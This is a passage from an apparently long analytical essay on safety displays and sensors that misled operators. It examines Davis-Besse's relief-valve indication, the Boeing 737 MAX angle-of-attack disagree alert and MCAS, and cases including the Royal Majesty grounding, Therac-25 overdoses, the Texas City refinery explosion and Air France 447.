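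The operator responsible for the coolant system had left his station to reset some equipment behind the control panels. He thought he was away for 20 to 30 seconds, but he was gone for about two minutes, during which the relief valve opened and closed twice. The plant's computers recorded the events that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:48:49 | Valve opens at 2,433 psi and closes three seconds later |
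| 1:50:09 | Valve opens at 2,434 psi and closes three seconds later |
| 1:51:18 | Valve opens at 2,435 psi and does not close |
| 1:51:42 | Operator starts to shut the block valve |
| 1:51:49 | Acoustic monitor shows less than 20% flow |
| 1:53:56 | Operator reopens the block valve |

The operator was back in time for the third opening. The indicator in front of him showed that the valve had received a signal to close, because the plant still used a command indicator six years after the accident that had made them notorious. The plant had added an acoustic monitor, as the rules required, but its light was on a wall several feet from his panel, and he did not look at it.

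The operator saw that another reading looked steady and concluded that the valve had closed. According to the NRC investigators, this reading was the water level in the pressurizer, and he was relying on his simulator training. According to a later NRC review, it was the pressure. The investigators' version is more likely, since the recorded pressure fell by almost 300 psi in the 24 seconds before he acted, and he had been watching it fall. If the investigators are right, he relied on the same reading that had misled the Three Mile Island crew, and that the NRC had warned operators not to trust on its own.

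Even so, he shut the block valve within about 20 seconds of when the relief valve should have closed, which was faster than at Beznau. He attributed the falling pressure to a spray valve he had left fully open, or to cold water reaching the steam generators again, and shut the block valve as a precaution. The later NRC review credits this to training since Three Mile Island, which had made operators more alert to relief-valve problems. How fast a crew isolates a stuck valve is therefore a poor measure of how well the valve's indicator works.

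Closing the block valve as a precaution stopped the leak, but the operator still mistakenly believed that the relief valve was closed. Two minutes later, he reopened the block valve so that the relief valve would be available if he needed it. The relief valve had by then closed by itself, which the NRC investigators call fortunate. If it had still been stuck open, he would have restarted the leak. The acoustic monitor could have warned him only in the seconds when steam was escaping, before he shut the block valve. After that, it would have read close to zero whether the relief valve was open or closed.

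### Why the sensor was not enough

Davis-Besse had met the main point of the rule. It had a sensor that responded to escaping steam and a control-room light that showed the result. But the indicator nearest the operator still showed the command, and he had to look away from his panel to see the sensor light. Replacing the command indicator with the sensor light, or putting the two side by side with the labels "signal" and "flow", would have made the measurement at least as easy to see as the command. Better placement would not have helped during the first two openings, when nobody was at the station, but an alarm loud enough to hear across the room might have.

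Operators also need a reason to check. This operator did not suspect the valve, and there were two other possible explanations for the falling pressure, one of which he had caused himself. A written step telling operators to read the acoustic monitor after every relief-valve opening would not have depended on his suspecting the valve. The check would have taken a few seconds, though he had little time during this event.

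Maintenance staff can make the same mistake as operators if they test only whether a command arrives. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Safety Relief Valves Fail to Provide Safety or Relief* describes a test at the Dresden plant in Illinois, in which a control room operator flipped a switch to open a relief valve. A worker stationed in the plant heard the click that meant the signal had arrived, but the valve stayed shut. Somebody noticed that failure, but when a relief valve failed to open on command at a plant run by Entergy, staff missed it even though the available readings showed it.

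At Beznau, the steam valves that failed at the start of the event had a wiring fault where two halves of the control circuit joined. Maintenance staff had missed it because they tested each half separately, and both passed. At Davis-Besse, nobody had tested the relief valve's mechanical operation or otherwise operated the valve for more than two years and nine months before the 1985 event. A sensor channel also needs to be tested as a whole, from the moving valve to the light that the operator reads.

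The NRC considered making the block valve close automatically, without relying on the operator to decide. Its staff decided against this because a false signal could shut the block valve when operators needed the relief valve to cool the core. They also noted that plants had made the relief valve less likely to open. At Three Mile Island, the valve had opened at 2,255 psi, before the reactor shut down. At Davis-Besse in 1985, the reactor shut down at 2,300 psi and the valve did not open until about 2,425 psi. In a milder disturbance, the pressure would not have reached the valve's setting, so operators would not have needed an indicator to tell them whether the valve had closed again.

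### The safety parameter display

Another remedy from the years after Three Mile Island was the safety parameter display system, which shows a reactor's most important safety readings on one screen. It was meant to spare operators from piecing together the state of the plant from hundreds of separate gauges. Davis-Besse's display had two channels, and both were out of service before the 1985 event began.

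The missing display mattered more for the steam generators than for the relief valve. Under the emergency procedure, operators were to switch to a last-resort cooling method once both steam generators were dry, defined as less than 8 inches of water, or a pressure below 960 psi and falling. The control room's level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, so 8 inches was hard to read, and no recorder showed whether the steam pressure was falling. The operators did not know that both generators were dry by this definition.

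According to the NRC review, the loss of the display contributed to the operators' failure to follow the procedure. It was probably not the only reason. The shift supervisor knew that he might need the last-resort method, which would have released radioactive coolant into the containment building and closed the plant for days. One of his operators recommended it, but he chose to wait for the crew to restart the backup pumps. The crew restarted them, and the core was not damaged.

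Other plants had problems similar to those at Davis-Besse. The NRC surveyed six operating plants in 1985 and found that two had no working safety parameter display, although their owners had reported meeting the requirement. Displays at three were out of service too often. At some plants, the display could mislead operators, and at others the operators did not accept it or managers gave it little support. The NRC had required the displays without specifying how reliable they had to be or how much of the time they had to work. Inspections up to May 1988 again found plants that had reported the work complete without meeting all the requirements.

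To estimate how much risk this added, NRC analysts treated a display that was out of service as equivalent to having none. For a display that gave misleading information, they assumed that operators would be 100 times as likely to miss relevant alarms, misdiagnose the event or make certain other errors. The factor of 100 was a deliberately pessimistic assumption rather than a measurement. The analysts also assumed, again pessimistically, that three-quarters of plants had a display that was out of service and the rest had a misleading one. Because they assumed that a misleading display is worse than none, their figures can't be used as evidence that it is.

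The valve sensors also need upkeep, and some plant owners have asked the NRC to relax the requirements for them, for example by letting a reactor run with a failed acoustic monitor until its next shutdown. They have a reasonable case, because repairs may require work inside the containment building and operators can still check the pipe thermometer and the drain tank. But the Three Mile Island crew explained away these same readings for more than two hours, so the readings are a weak substitute unless operators know that the monitor has failed and have clear instructions for interpreting them.

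## The missing sensor-disagreement alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner entered service in May 2017. If one of its sensors gave a false reading, an alert should have exposed it, but the alert did not work on most aircraft. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the sensor reading was correct and the operator did not look at it.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Regulators then grounded the aircraft until late 2020.

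### Angle of attack and MCAS

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wings, and the aircraft loses lift, or stalls. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, which turn to line up with the airflow.

According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), one signal from each vane goes to a computer that controls the stick shaker, which rattles the pilots' control columns to warn of a stall. Another goes to a unit that uses the angle to calculate airspeed and altitude for the pilot on that side, and passes the angle on to the flight controls. One bad vane can therefore set off a false stall warning, distort one pilot's airspeed and altitude, and give the flight controls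 a wrong input.

The software that pushed the nose down was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires aircraft to be designed so that pilots must pull harder on the column as the angle of attack increases. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the FAA order that set the conditions for the aircraft's return to service, explains that the 737 MAX relied on MCAS to meet this rule. If a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

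The aircraft had two flight control computers, but only one ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the angle-of-attack vane on its own side. The left computer ran MCAS on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. MCAS therefore relied on one vane's measurement and could not detect an error in it.

Boeing at first limited each MCAS movement to 0.6° of stabilizer travel, then raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests. The stabilizer could travel only 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could move it to its limit. Pilots could reverse the movement with trim switches on the control column, but if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling the column back, which interrupted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. Pilots could stop it with two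 switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor, but their manuals did not mention MCAS.

Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "hazardous" failure is one in 10 million hours, which generally requires two sensors. KNKT argues that Boeing should have used the "hazardous" rating. It counts 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million hours of 737 flights, or about one in 10 million hours. Such failures were rare, but Boeing had enough experience of them to plan for one.

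### The alert and the optional dial

The disagree alert displays "AOA DISAGREE" in front of both pilots when the vanes' readings differ by 10° or more for 10 seconds in a row. It works only in flight, because a vane gives no reliable reading on a stationary aircraft. Boeing introduced it in 2006 on the 737 NG, the previous generation, at a customer's request, and intended it to be standard on the MAX. Airlines could also pay for a dial that showed the angle of attack. Fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had this dial.

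*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reconstructs how the alert came to depend on the dial. A supplier now called Collins Aerospace wrote the display software to Boeing's specifications. In January 2014, a joint review led Boeing to require a link between the alert and the dial. In June, Collins noticed that the detailed requirements did not mention the link and asked Boeing to clarify. Boeing replied in November that the alert should not depend on the dial, and the software versions Collins delivered in early 2015 followed that instruction.

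The alert became dependent on the dial again as a side effect of another repair. In May 2015, Boeing reported that the alert could appear together with a flag that meant a vane's data were invalid, in which case the alert would be comparing a good reading with a meaningless one. In July, Collins changed the software to show the alert only when the dial was on the screen, using the dial's presence as a stand-in for valid data. As a result, the alert could never appear on an aircraft without a dial.

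Boeing's staff retested the software, found that the flag and the alert no longer appeared together, and accepted it. They had confirmed that the fault was fixed but evidently had not checked whether the alert still worked on an aircraft without the dial. Boeing later publicly blamed the supplier. Much of the committee's chronology comes from a letter by Collins's lawyer, who had an interest in spreading the blame. However, review records and problem reports support it, and one of those reports shows that Boeing approved the change.

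### From discovery to disclosure

Boeing found the fault during tests three months after the aircraft entered service.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | Boeing discovers that the alert works only on aircraft with the dial |
| September 2017 | Boeing decides to leave the correction to a software update due in 2020 |
| August 2018 | Boeing issues a manual to Lion Air that describes a working alert |
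| 29 October 2018 | The Lion Air aircraft crashes; Boeing afterwards tells the FAA about the fault |
| 6 November 2018 | Boeing's bulletin to pilots mentions the alert, "if AOA indicator option is installed" |
| December 2018 | A Boeing review board concludes that the fault is not a safety issue |
| February 2019 | An FAA board agrees, and the FAA certifies corrected software |
| 10 March 2019 | The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashes |
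| May 2019 | Boeing explains the fault in a public statement, after press reports |

Boeing planned to release the 2020 update when a larger model, the MAX 10, arrived. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the delay. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft, and the alert did not work on about 200 of them.

Boeing could have warned pilots without waiting for new software. In October 2017, one employee wrote that pilots needed a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". A colleague preferred to send airlines a routine notice, because Boeing did not consider the alert a safety matter and had no procedure for pilots to follow without it. Boeing drafted the notice but never sent it. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of its commercial aircraft division, told Congress in 2019 that he was not sure why.

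Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the committee in July 2019 that safety regulations did not require the alert. But Boeing had included it in the design that the FAA approved, so it had to deliver every aircraft with a working alert.

### A silent alert as evidence

On the MAX, one vane measured the angle of attack wrongly, and MCAS and one pilot's instruments used the faulty reading. Comparing it with the other vane's reading would have exposed the error, but on most aircraft the pilots never saw the result of that comparison. No display on the MAX presented a command as a fact, unlike at Three Mile Island, where operators read a command indicator as a measurement.

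The cases are alike in that people could take a dark display as good news. Pilots who had flown the 737 NG knew the alert, and according to the MAX manual, their new aircraft had it too. On aircraft where the alert worked, a dark alert was good evidence that the vanes agreed to within 10°. On the others it stayed dark whether the vanes agreed or not, so it gave no evidence about whether they agreed, just as the dark relief-valve light gave no evidence about the valve's position after the signal to open had ended.

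Suppose a pilot had known that the alert did not work on 80% of aircraft, but not whether it worked on this one. The alert would stay dark at least 80% of the time when the vanes disagreed and always when they agreed, so a dark alert should have lowered the pilot's estimate of the odds that the vanes disagreed by no more than a fifth. Pilots who trusted the manual had reason to lower that estimate almost to zero.

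KNKT concludes that crews would not have known the alert could not appear, and that this significantly reduced their awareness of the aircraft's condition. This conclusion is an inference from the pilots' manuals and training. A pilot who never thought about the alert would have gone without its warning, but would not have wrongly concluded from its absence that the sensors agreed.

### The Lion Air aircraft's last two flights

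On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor because the captain's airspeed and altitude displays had repeatedly failed. The replacement, which Xtra Aerospace of Florida had repaired, read about 21° too high. KNKT thinks Xtra most likely miscalibrated it. When Boeing repeated the installation test with a misaligned sensor, the sensor failed the test. The engineer had not recorded his test values, so KNKT could not establish what went wrong in Denpasar.

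On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the stick shaker ran from take-off to landing. Messages showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain handed control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and decided that his own were wrong. After almost four minutes and 12 MCAS activations, the crew cut power to the stabilizer motor with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and flew on to Jakarta.

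In the maintenance log, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude messages and a pressure light for the system that gives the control column its feel. He did not mention the stick shaker or the switches that had stopped the nose-down movements. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the left-hand air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and ran tests, which the aircraft passed. He released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m., less than four hours before its next flight.

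The engineer had followed the fault-finding procedure for the altitude message. Neither that procedure nor the one for the airspeed message called for a check of the angle-of-attack values. The airspeed procedure listed six possible repairs in order of likelihood, and replacing the angle-of-attack sensor was fifth. The procedure for the AOA DISAGREE alert did require the check, but that alert was missing.

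KNKT concludes that, if the alert had appeared, the crew would most likely have logged it and the correct procedure would have revealed the fault. World of Aviation quotes the investigators' list of contributing factors, which includes the loss of this help to maintenance staff. The argument is persuasive because the captain did log the warnings that appeared as messages or lights. But it assumes that the engineer would have done the check properly. He had omitted a leak test from the procedure he did follow, and a colleague in Denpasar had already missed the error. A complete log entry could also have led him to the vane, because it would have described a stall warning that lasted the whole flight.

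The case for the alert is weaker on the accident flight. The flight recorder shows the 21° difference between the vanes before take-off. The aircraft left the ground at 6:20:40 a.m., so a working alert should have appeared at about 6:20:50. The pilots would have had about 100 seconds' notice of the disagreement before MCAS first acted at 6:22:33, when the flaps were fully retracted.

By then the pilots also had the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude messages. With the alert, they could have seen that these probably had a common source. But its procedure contained no action, only a caution that airspeed and altitude might be wrong. Nothing in their manuals connected a faulty vane with nose-down movements of the stabilizer, so the alert would not have helped them work out what MCAS was about to do or how to stop it.

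The captain kept the aircraft under control for several minutes by countering each MCAS activation with his trim switches. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. The first officer used the switches too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

### Boeing and the investigators

Boeing says that the alert gave pilots "supplemental information", and that airspeed, altitude and other basic readings were enough to fly safely. The FAA's review board found in February 2019 that the alert's absence "did not represent an unsafe condition". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure condemned Boeing's silence but accepted that the company's actions may not have directly endangered any aircraft. However, Boeing also told the committee that the alert would help people understand the effects of an undetected sensor failure.

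KNKT found that the missing alert made the fault harder for pilots and maintenance staff to diagnose, and harder for maintenance staff to correct. Even if Boeing and the FAA are right that a crew can fly without the alert, KNKT could still be right that an aircraft with it would have been less likely to leave Jakarta with a faulty vane. The evidence for the effect on maintenance is better, because KNKT can cite the procedure that the alert would have triggered.

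Boeing considered maintenance when it decided to wait, noting that engineers would still have other alerts, such as those for a stuck or bent vane. Those alerts did not lead the engineer in Jakarta to a badly calibrated vane. He did not record what the maintenance computer showed, so it is unclear whether it showed anything useful.

### The Ethiopian crash

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the report, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false angle-of-attack reading and lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first contributing factor. According to AirInsight, the investigators attributed the false reading to a heating failure in the left vane, probably caused by an electrical fault. The pilots had no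 disagree alert because Ethiopian Airlines had not bought the angle-of-attack dial.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) rejected this explanation of the reading. It found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off, and complained that the Ethiopian report omitted its evidence. According to the FAA, a counterweight inside the sensor drops after such a strike, which makes the sensor read high. If the NTSB is right, the vane was sound before the flight, so maintenance staff could not have found the fault in advance and the alert could have helped only the pilots.

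The alert might have meant more to the Ethiopian Airlines crew than to the Lion Air crew. Boeing's bulletin of November 2018 had warned that false angle-of-attack data could cause nose-down movements of the stabilizer, and it listed the alert among the signs. The NTSB notes that Boeing had given airlines information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash. The bulletin also said that the alert depended on the optional dial, so a pilot who had read it closely would have known that the absence of an alert did not mean the sensors agreed.

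The same dispute gives a reason to doubt that the alert would have changed the outcome. The Ethiopian report concluded that the crew saw no airspeed or altitude disagreement messages. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB disagreed and wanted the investigators to examine why the pilots neither discussed these messages nor acted on them. If the NTSB is right, the pilots did not respond to two disagreement messages, and a third might have made no difference.

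France's investigation agency, the BEA, also faulted the crew. The summary in its *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* names a damaged sensor, inappropriate crew actions and the activation of MCAS. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes the agency's view that the crew's actions contributed even before MCAS first activated. The NTSB argued that the pilots could have kept control by reducing thrust and using their trim switches. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* stresses that neither agency was defending Boeing. Both accepted that MCAS caused the crash but objected to a draft that presented it as the only cause.

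Neither of the crashed aircraft had a working alert, but that could easily be chance. About 80% of the fleet lacked one, so two aircraft picked at random would both have lacked it about 64% of the time.

### The repair

The FAA order of November 2020 changed both MCAS and the alert. MCAS now uses both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turns on a light labelled "SPEED TRIM FAIL". The airline must repair the fault before the aircraft flies again. New display software makes the disagree alert work on every aircraft, with or without the dial, but its threshold is still 10° for 10 seconds. If the vanes differ by 7° for that long, MCAS switches off and its failure light comes on, but the disagree alert does not appear.

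The FAA distinguishes two kinds of sensor failure. In one, the electronics detect a broken circuit and mark the data as invalid. In the other, the circuit works and the data look valid but are wrong, as happened in both crashes. Comparing the two vanes catches the second kind. But after a failure of the first kind, MCAS keeps working with the remaining vane and again has no second reading to check it against. If that vane also gave a false reading on the same flight, MCAS could still push the nose down by mistake.

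The repair therefore also limits the harm a false reading can do. MCAS can act only once each time the measured angle exceeds the threshold, and it cannot move the stabilizer too far for the pilots to control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. The FAA judged two such failures on one flight to be extremely improbable, but tested the combination and found that pilots could cope with it.

Several groups asked for a message to tell pilots when MCAS is active. The FAA refused, partly because pilots can see and hear two large trim wheels beside their seats turn whenever the stabilizer moves. The wheels show this movement directly, and a mechanical fault in a display cannot hide them. But Boeing had relied on the same argument when it first assessed MCAS, and KNKT found that the noise of the stick shaker might have kept the Lion Air pilots from hearing the wheels. The new limits on MCAS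 are a stronger argument for the FAA's decision, because a pilot who doesn't notice the wheels turning now has much less to correct.

### Two vanes and three

Comparing two vanes can reveal an error but cannot show which vane is wrong. If the left vane reads 24° and the right one reads 3°, the left could be 21° too high or the right 21° too low. With a third source, the software can reject the reading that disagrees with the other two.

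| Left vane | Right vane | Third source | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24° | None | None | Nothing |
| 24° | 3° | None | One vane is wrong, but not which |
| 24° | 3° | 4° | The left vane is very probably wrong |
| 24° | 24° | 4° | The third source seems wrong, although it is nearly right |

Suppose, for illustration, that each source goes wrong on one flight in 10,000, independently of the others. When two equally reliable vanes disagree, there is a 50% chance that the left one is wrong. If a third source agrees with the right vane, the left vane can be correct only if the other two have both gone wrong by about the same amount, which is at least 10,000 times less likely than a fault in the left vane alone. But if both vanes share a fault, such as the same calibration error, they will outvote the only good source, as the last line of the table shows.

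The families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims and the British Airline Pilots Association were among those who asked for at least three sources of angle-of-attack data. The FAA replied that the number needed depends on what has to happen after a failure. A system that an aircraft needs at all times must keep working when one sensor fails, so it has to identify the bad sensor and carry on with the others. The 737 MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS, so the software only needs to detect the disagreement and switch MCAS off, which it can do with two vanes.

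Pilots always need to know the airspeed. The 737 MAX has a third, standby set of instruments with its own pressure probe, so they can check which of the two main readings it agrees with. Under the checklist for unreliable airspeed, they compare all three readings with a table once the aircraft is steady. The Lion Air aircraft was never steady on its last flight, because MCAS kept moving the stabilizer. The two main airspeed readings also differed by only about 15 knots, and the checklist treats a reading as unreliable when it is more than 20 knots out.

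In December 2022, the US Congress went further than the FAA and required every 737 MAX to have a third source of angle-of-attack data. Software calculates this third value from other measurements instead of taking it from another vane, so it should be less likely to share the vanes' faults. Aircraft already in service must comply within three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10.

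## Five other cases of misleading displays

At Three Mile Island, a light showed the command sent to a valve, and on most 737 MAX aircraft a software dependency disabled an alert. In the five cases below, displays misled people because the connection between the equipment and the screen failed at some other point. The cases involve a ship, a hospital machine, a refinery, an airliner and another nuclear plant.

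| Case | What the display showed | Actual state | Where the connection failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | A ship on its planned track | 17 miles off track | The satellite receiver had lost its antenna and was estimating the position |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Correct settings and almost no dose | A massive overdose | Part of the software missed a correction, and the dose sensors could not measure the beam |
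| Texas City, 2005 | A high but falling liquid level | A tower filling to the top | The liquid was far above the gauge's range |
| Air France 447, 2009 | No stall warning | A stalled aircraft | The computers had rejected the readings that the warning needed |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Water in the steam generators | Steam generators boiling dry | A short circuit had cut power to the instruments |

### The *Royal Majesty*

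On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its officers thought they were in the Boston shipping lanes, 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver, which came apart about 52 minutes after departure. The cruise line had set up the receiver to switch to *dead reckoning* when it lost the satellites. In this mode, it calculated the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed, without correcting for wind and current. An east-north-easterly wind was pushing the ship off its track, and the error grew by about half a mile an hour on average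 over the next 33 hours or so.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second, showing the letters "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen, and marking the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. It also closed a switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officers probably could not hear the chirps.

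The autopilot's software ignored the "invalid" mark. Its designers at STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields, while the receiver's designers at Raytheon expected other equipment to read the mark. As a result, the map on the console kept showing the ship close to its planned track and did not distinguish an estimated position from a measured one.

The autopilot also had a loud alarm that sounded if its own dead-reckoned position differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This was a useful check while the receiver was using satellites. Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost exactly while the ship drifted. The crew had reason to trust the alarm, because it had usually gone off during earlier, brief losses of the satellite signal. They also plotted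 the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver.

The ship also had Loran-C, an independent navigation system that uses radio stations on land. If the ship drifted steadily, the error was about a mile after two hours, no more than the difference the officers expected between the two systems near Bermuda. By five o'clock the next afternoon, it would have been about 14 miles. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at five and at six and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

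The map also shaped how the officers interpreted other evidence. In the NTSB's words, they were "sailing the map display". The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about when and where he expected the one at the entrance to the shipping lanes, and did not confirm it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. On the next watch, lookouts reported unexpected red lights, but the officer in charge did nothing. He never saw the second buoy in the lanes but told the captain that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, and again the officer did nothing. The depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at its harbour setting of zero.

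### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it hit a metal target with an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment, and a filter then evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it could kill the patient. The previous model had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software. It gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

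The best-documented Therac-25 accidents took place at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how an operator there typed "x" for X-ray on 21 March 1986, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The screen showed the corrected entry, marked the settings "verified" and displayed "beam ready".

The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. Because of a programming error, the part of the software that chose the beam settings could miss a correction typed during that time. The part that positioned the turntable used the corrected entry, so the turntable was in position for electrons while the beam was set for X-rays. The screen showed what the operator had typed, not how the machine was set. The fault appeared only when someone edited quickly, as this operator could after long practice.

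When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. The dose display read 6 units, although she had requested 202. She assumed that the patient had received too little and pressed the key to continue, which gave him a second burst. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died five months later. Another patient at the centre received an overdose in the same way on 11 April and died three weeks later.

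The dose reading was low because the radiation exceeded the limit of what the sensors, called ion chambers, could measure. According to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) memo, the software did not alert operators when this happened. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, had the same problem when he reproduced the fault. He first measured about 804 rads, then realised that his own ion chamber had also reached its limit. He extended its range and found that the dose was over 4,000 rads.

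In the last accident, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, the sensors probably did not detect the beam at all. A different software error let the beam come on with the turntable in a position meant only for using a lamp to line up the patient. That position had no ion chamber, because the designers expected no beam there. According to Leveson and Turner, the console showed only the 7 rads from two earlier film exposures, while the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads.

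A low reading could therefore mean very little radiation or far too much. Operators had good reason to assume it meant too little. A therapist at another clinic reported that the machine stopped about 40 times on some days for apparent underdoses. The Tyler operator had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

The patients provided the best evidence of an overdose. The first Tyler patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Patients at other hospitals had already complained of burning. But after an earlier injury in Yakima, the manufacturer, AECL, told the hospital there that the machine could not have caused it. AECL also told the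 Tyler physicist that it knew of no overdoses. Staff therefore looked for other causes, including an electric shock and a patient's heating pad.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

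The level gauge measured only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) compares the gauge's readings with the actual level, which investigators calculated afterwards.

| Time | Gauge reading | Height it represented | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
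| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The reading fell as the tower warmed up, possibly because liquid becomes less dense as it warms, so a gauge that measures level by buoyancy or weight reads lower even when it is completely submerged. If the reading had stayed at 100%, the operator might have suspected that the liquid was above the gauge. He thought that the level normally dropped during heating and that the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed on the scale.

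The tower had two high-level alarms. One went off at 3:09 a.m., while the night shift was filling the tower, and stayed on until the explosion. It was correct, but operators routinely filled the tower above the alarm point during start-ups, so it didn't indicate anything unusual to them. The other, a backup, never sounded. The tower also had a sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, but residue had made it unreadable for several years.

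The flow meters offered another check, showing about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving it. The outflow reading was false, because the outlet valve was shut. Even so, the two readings implied the tower was gaining more than 600 barrels an hour, which was hard to reconcile with a falling level. The control screen did not make this imbalance clear. The operator also didn't know that the night shift had already filled the pipes and heat exchangers, so he could reasonably have thought some of the liquid was going there.

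Shortly before 1 p.m., the operator became concerned that no liquid was leaving the tower and opened the outlet valve. The hot liquid flowing out passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The tower's contents expanded, and it overflowed at 1:14 p.m., although the amount of liquid in it had started to fall. A correct level reading at 1 p.m. might have come too late, but one at 11 a.m. would have left two hours to stop the pumps.

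The Chemical Safety Board blamed other factors as well as the gauge. It found that managers had allowed the start-up despite earlier reports of faults in the level gauge and sight glass, and that the operators were probably exhausted after at least 29 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) is the official account. Ice in the airspeed probes had made their readings unreliable. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France already knew of weaknesses in the probes, and work to replace them had begun two days before the crash.

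The pilot at the controls kept raising the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped although the aircraft was still stalled.

The warning depended on the aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes, which are unreliable without enough airflow, so the computers treated the vanes' readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. In the stall, the measured airspeed fell below that limit, the computers rejected the readings, and the warning went silent.

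The angle of attack could be dangerous, safe or unknown, but the stall warning could only be on or off, so silence could mean either "safe" or "unknown". Leveson's advice to mark missing values as "unknown" would not have been enough here, because the computers already treated the readings as invalid. The pilots also needed a message that the stall warning had stopped working.

The rule could also restart the warning when a pilot lowered the nose, which is the right way to recover from a stall, because the measured speed could then rise above 60 knots. This seems to have happened. bearfoil and pattern_is_full (2011), discussing an early account of the flight on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, note that the warning returned when the pilot lowered the nose and that he then stopped lowering it. It is uncertain whether he stopped because of the warning.

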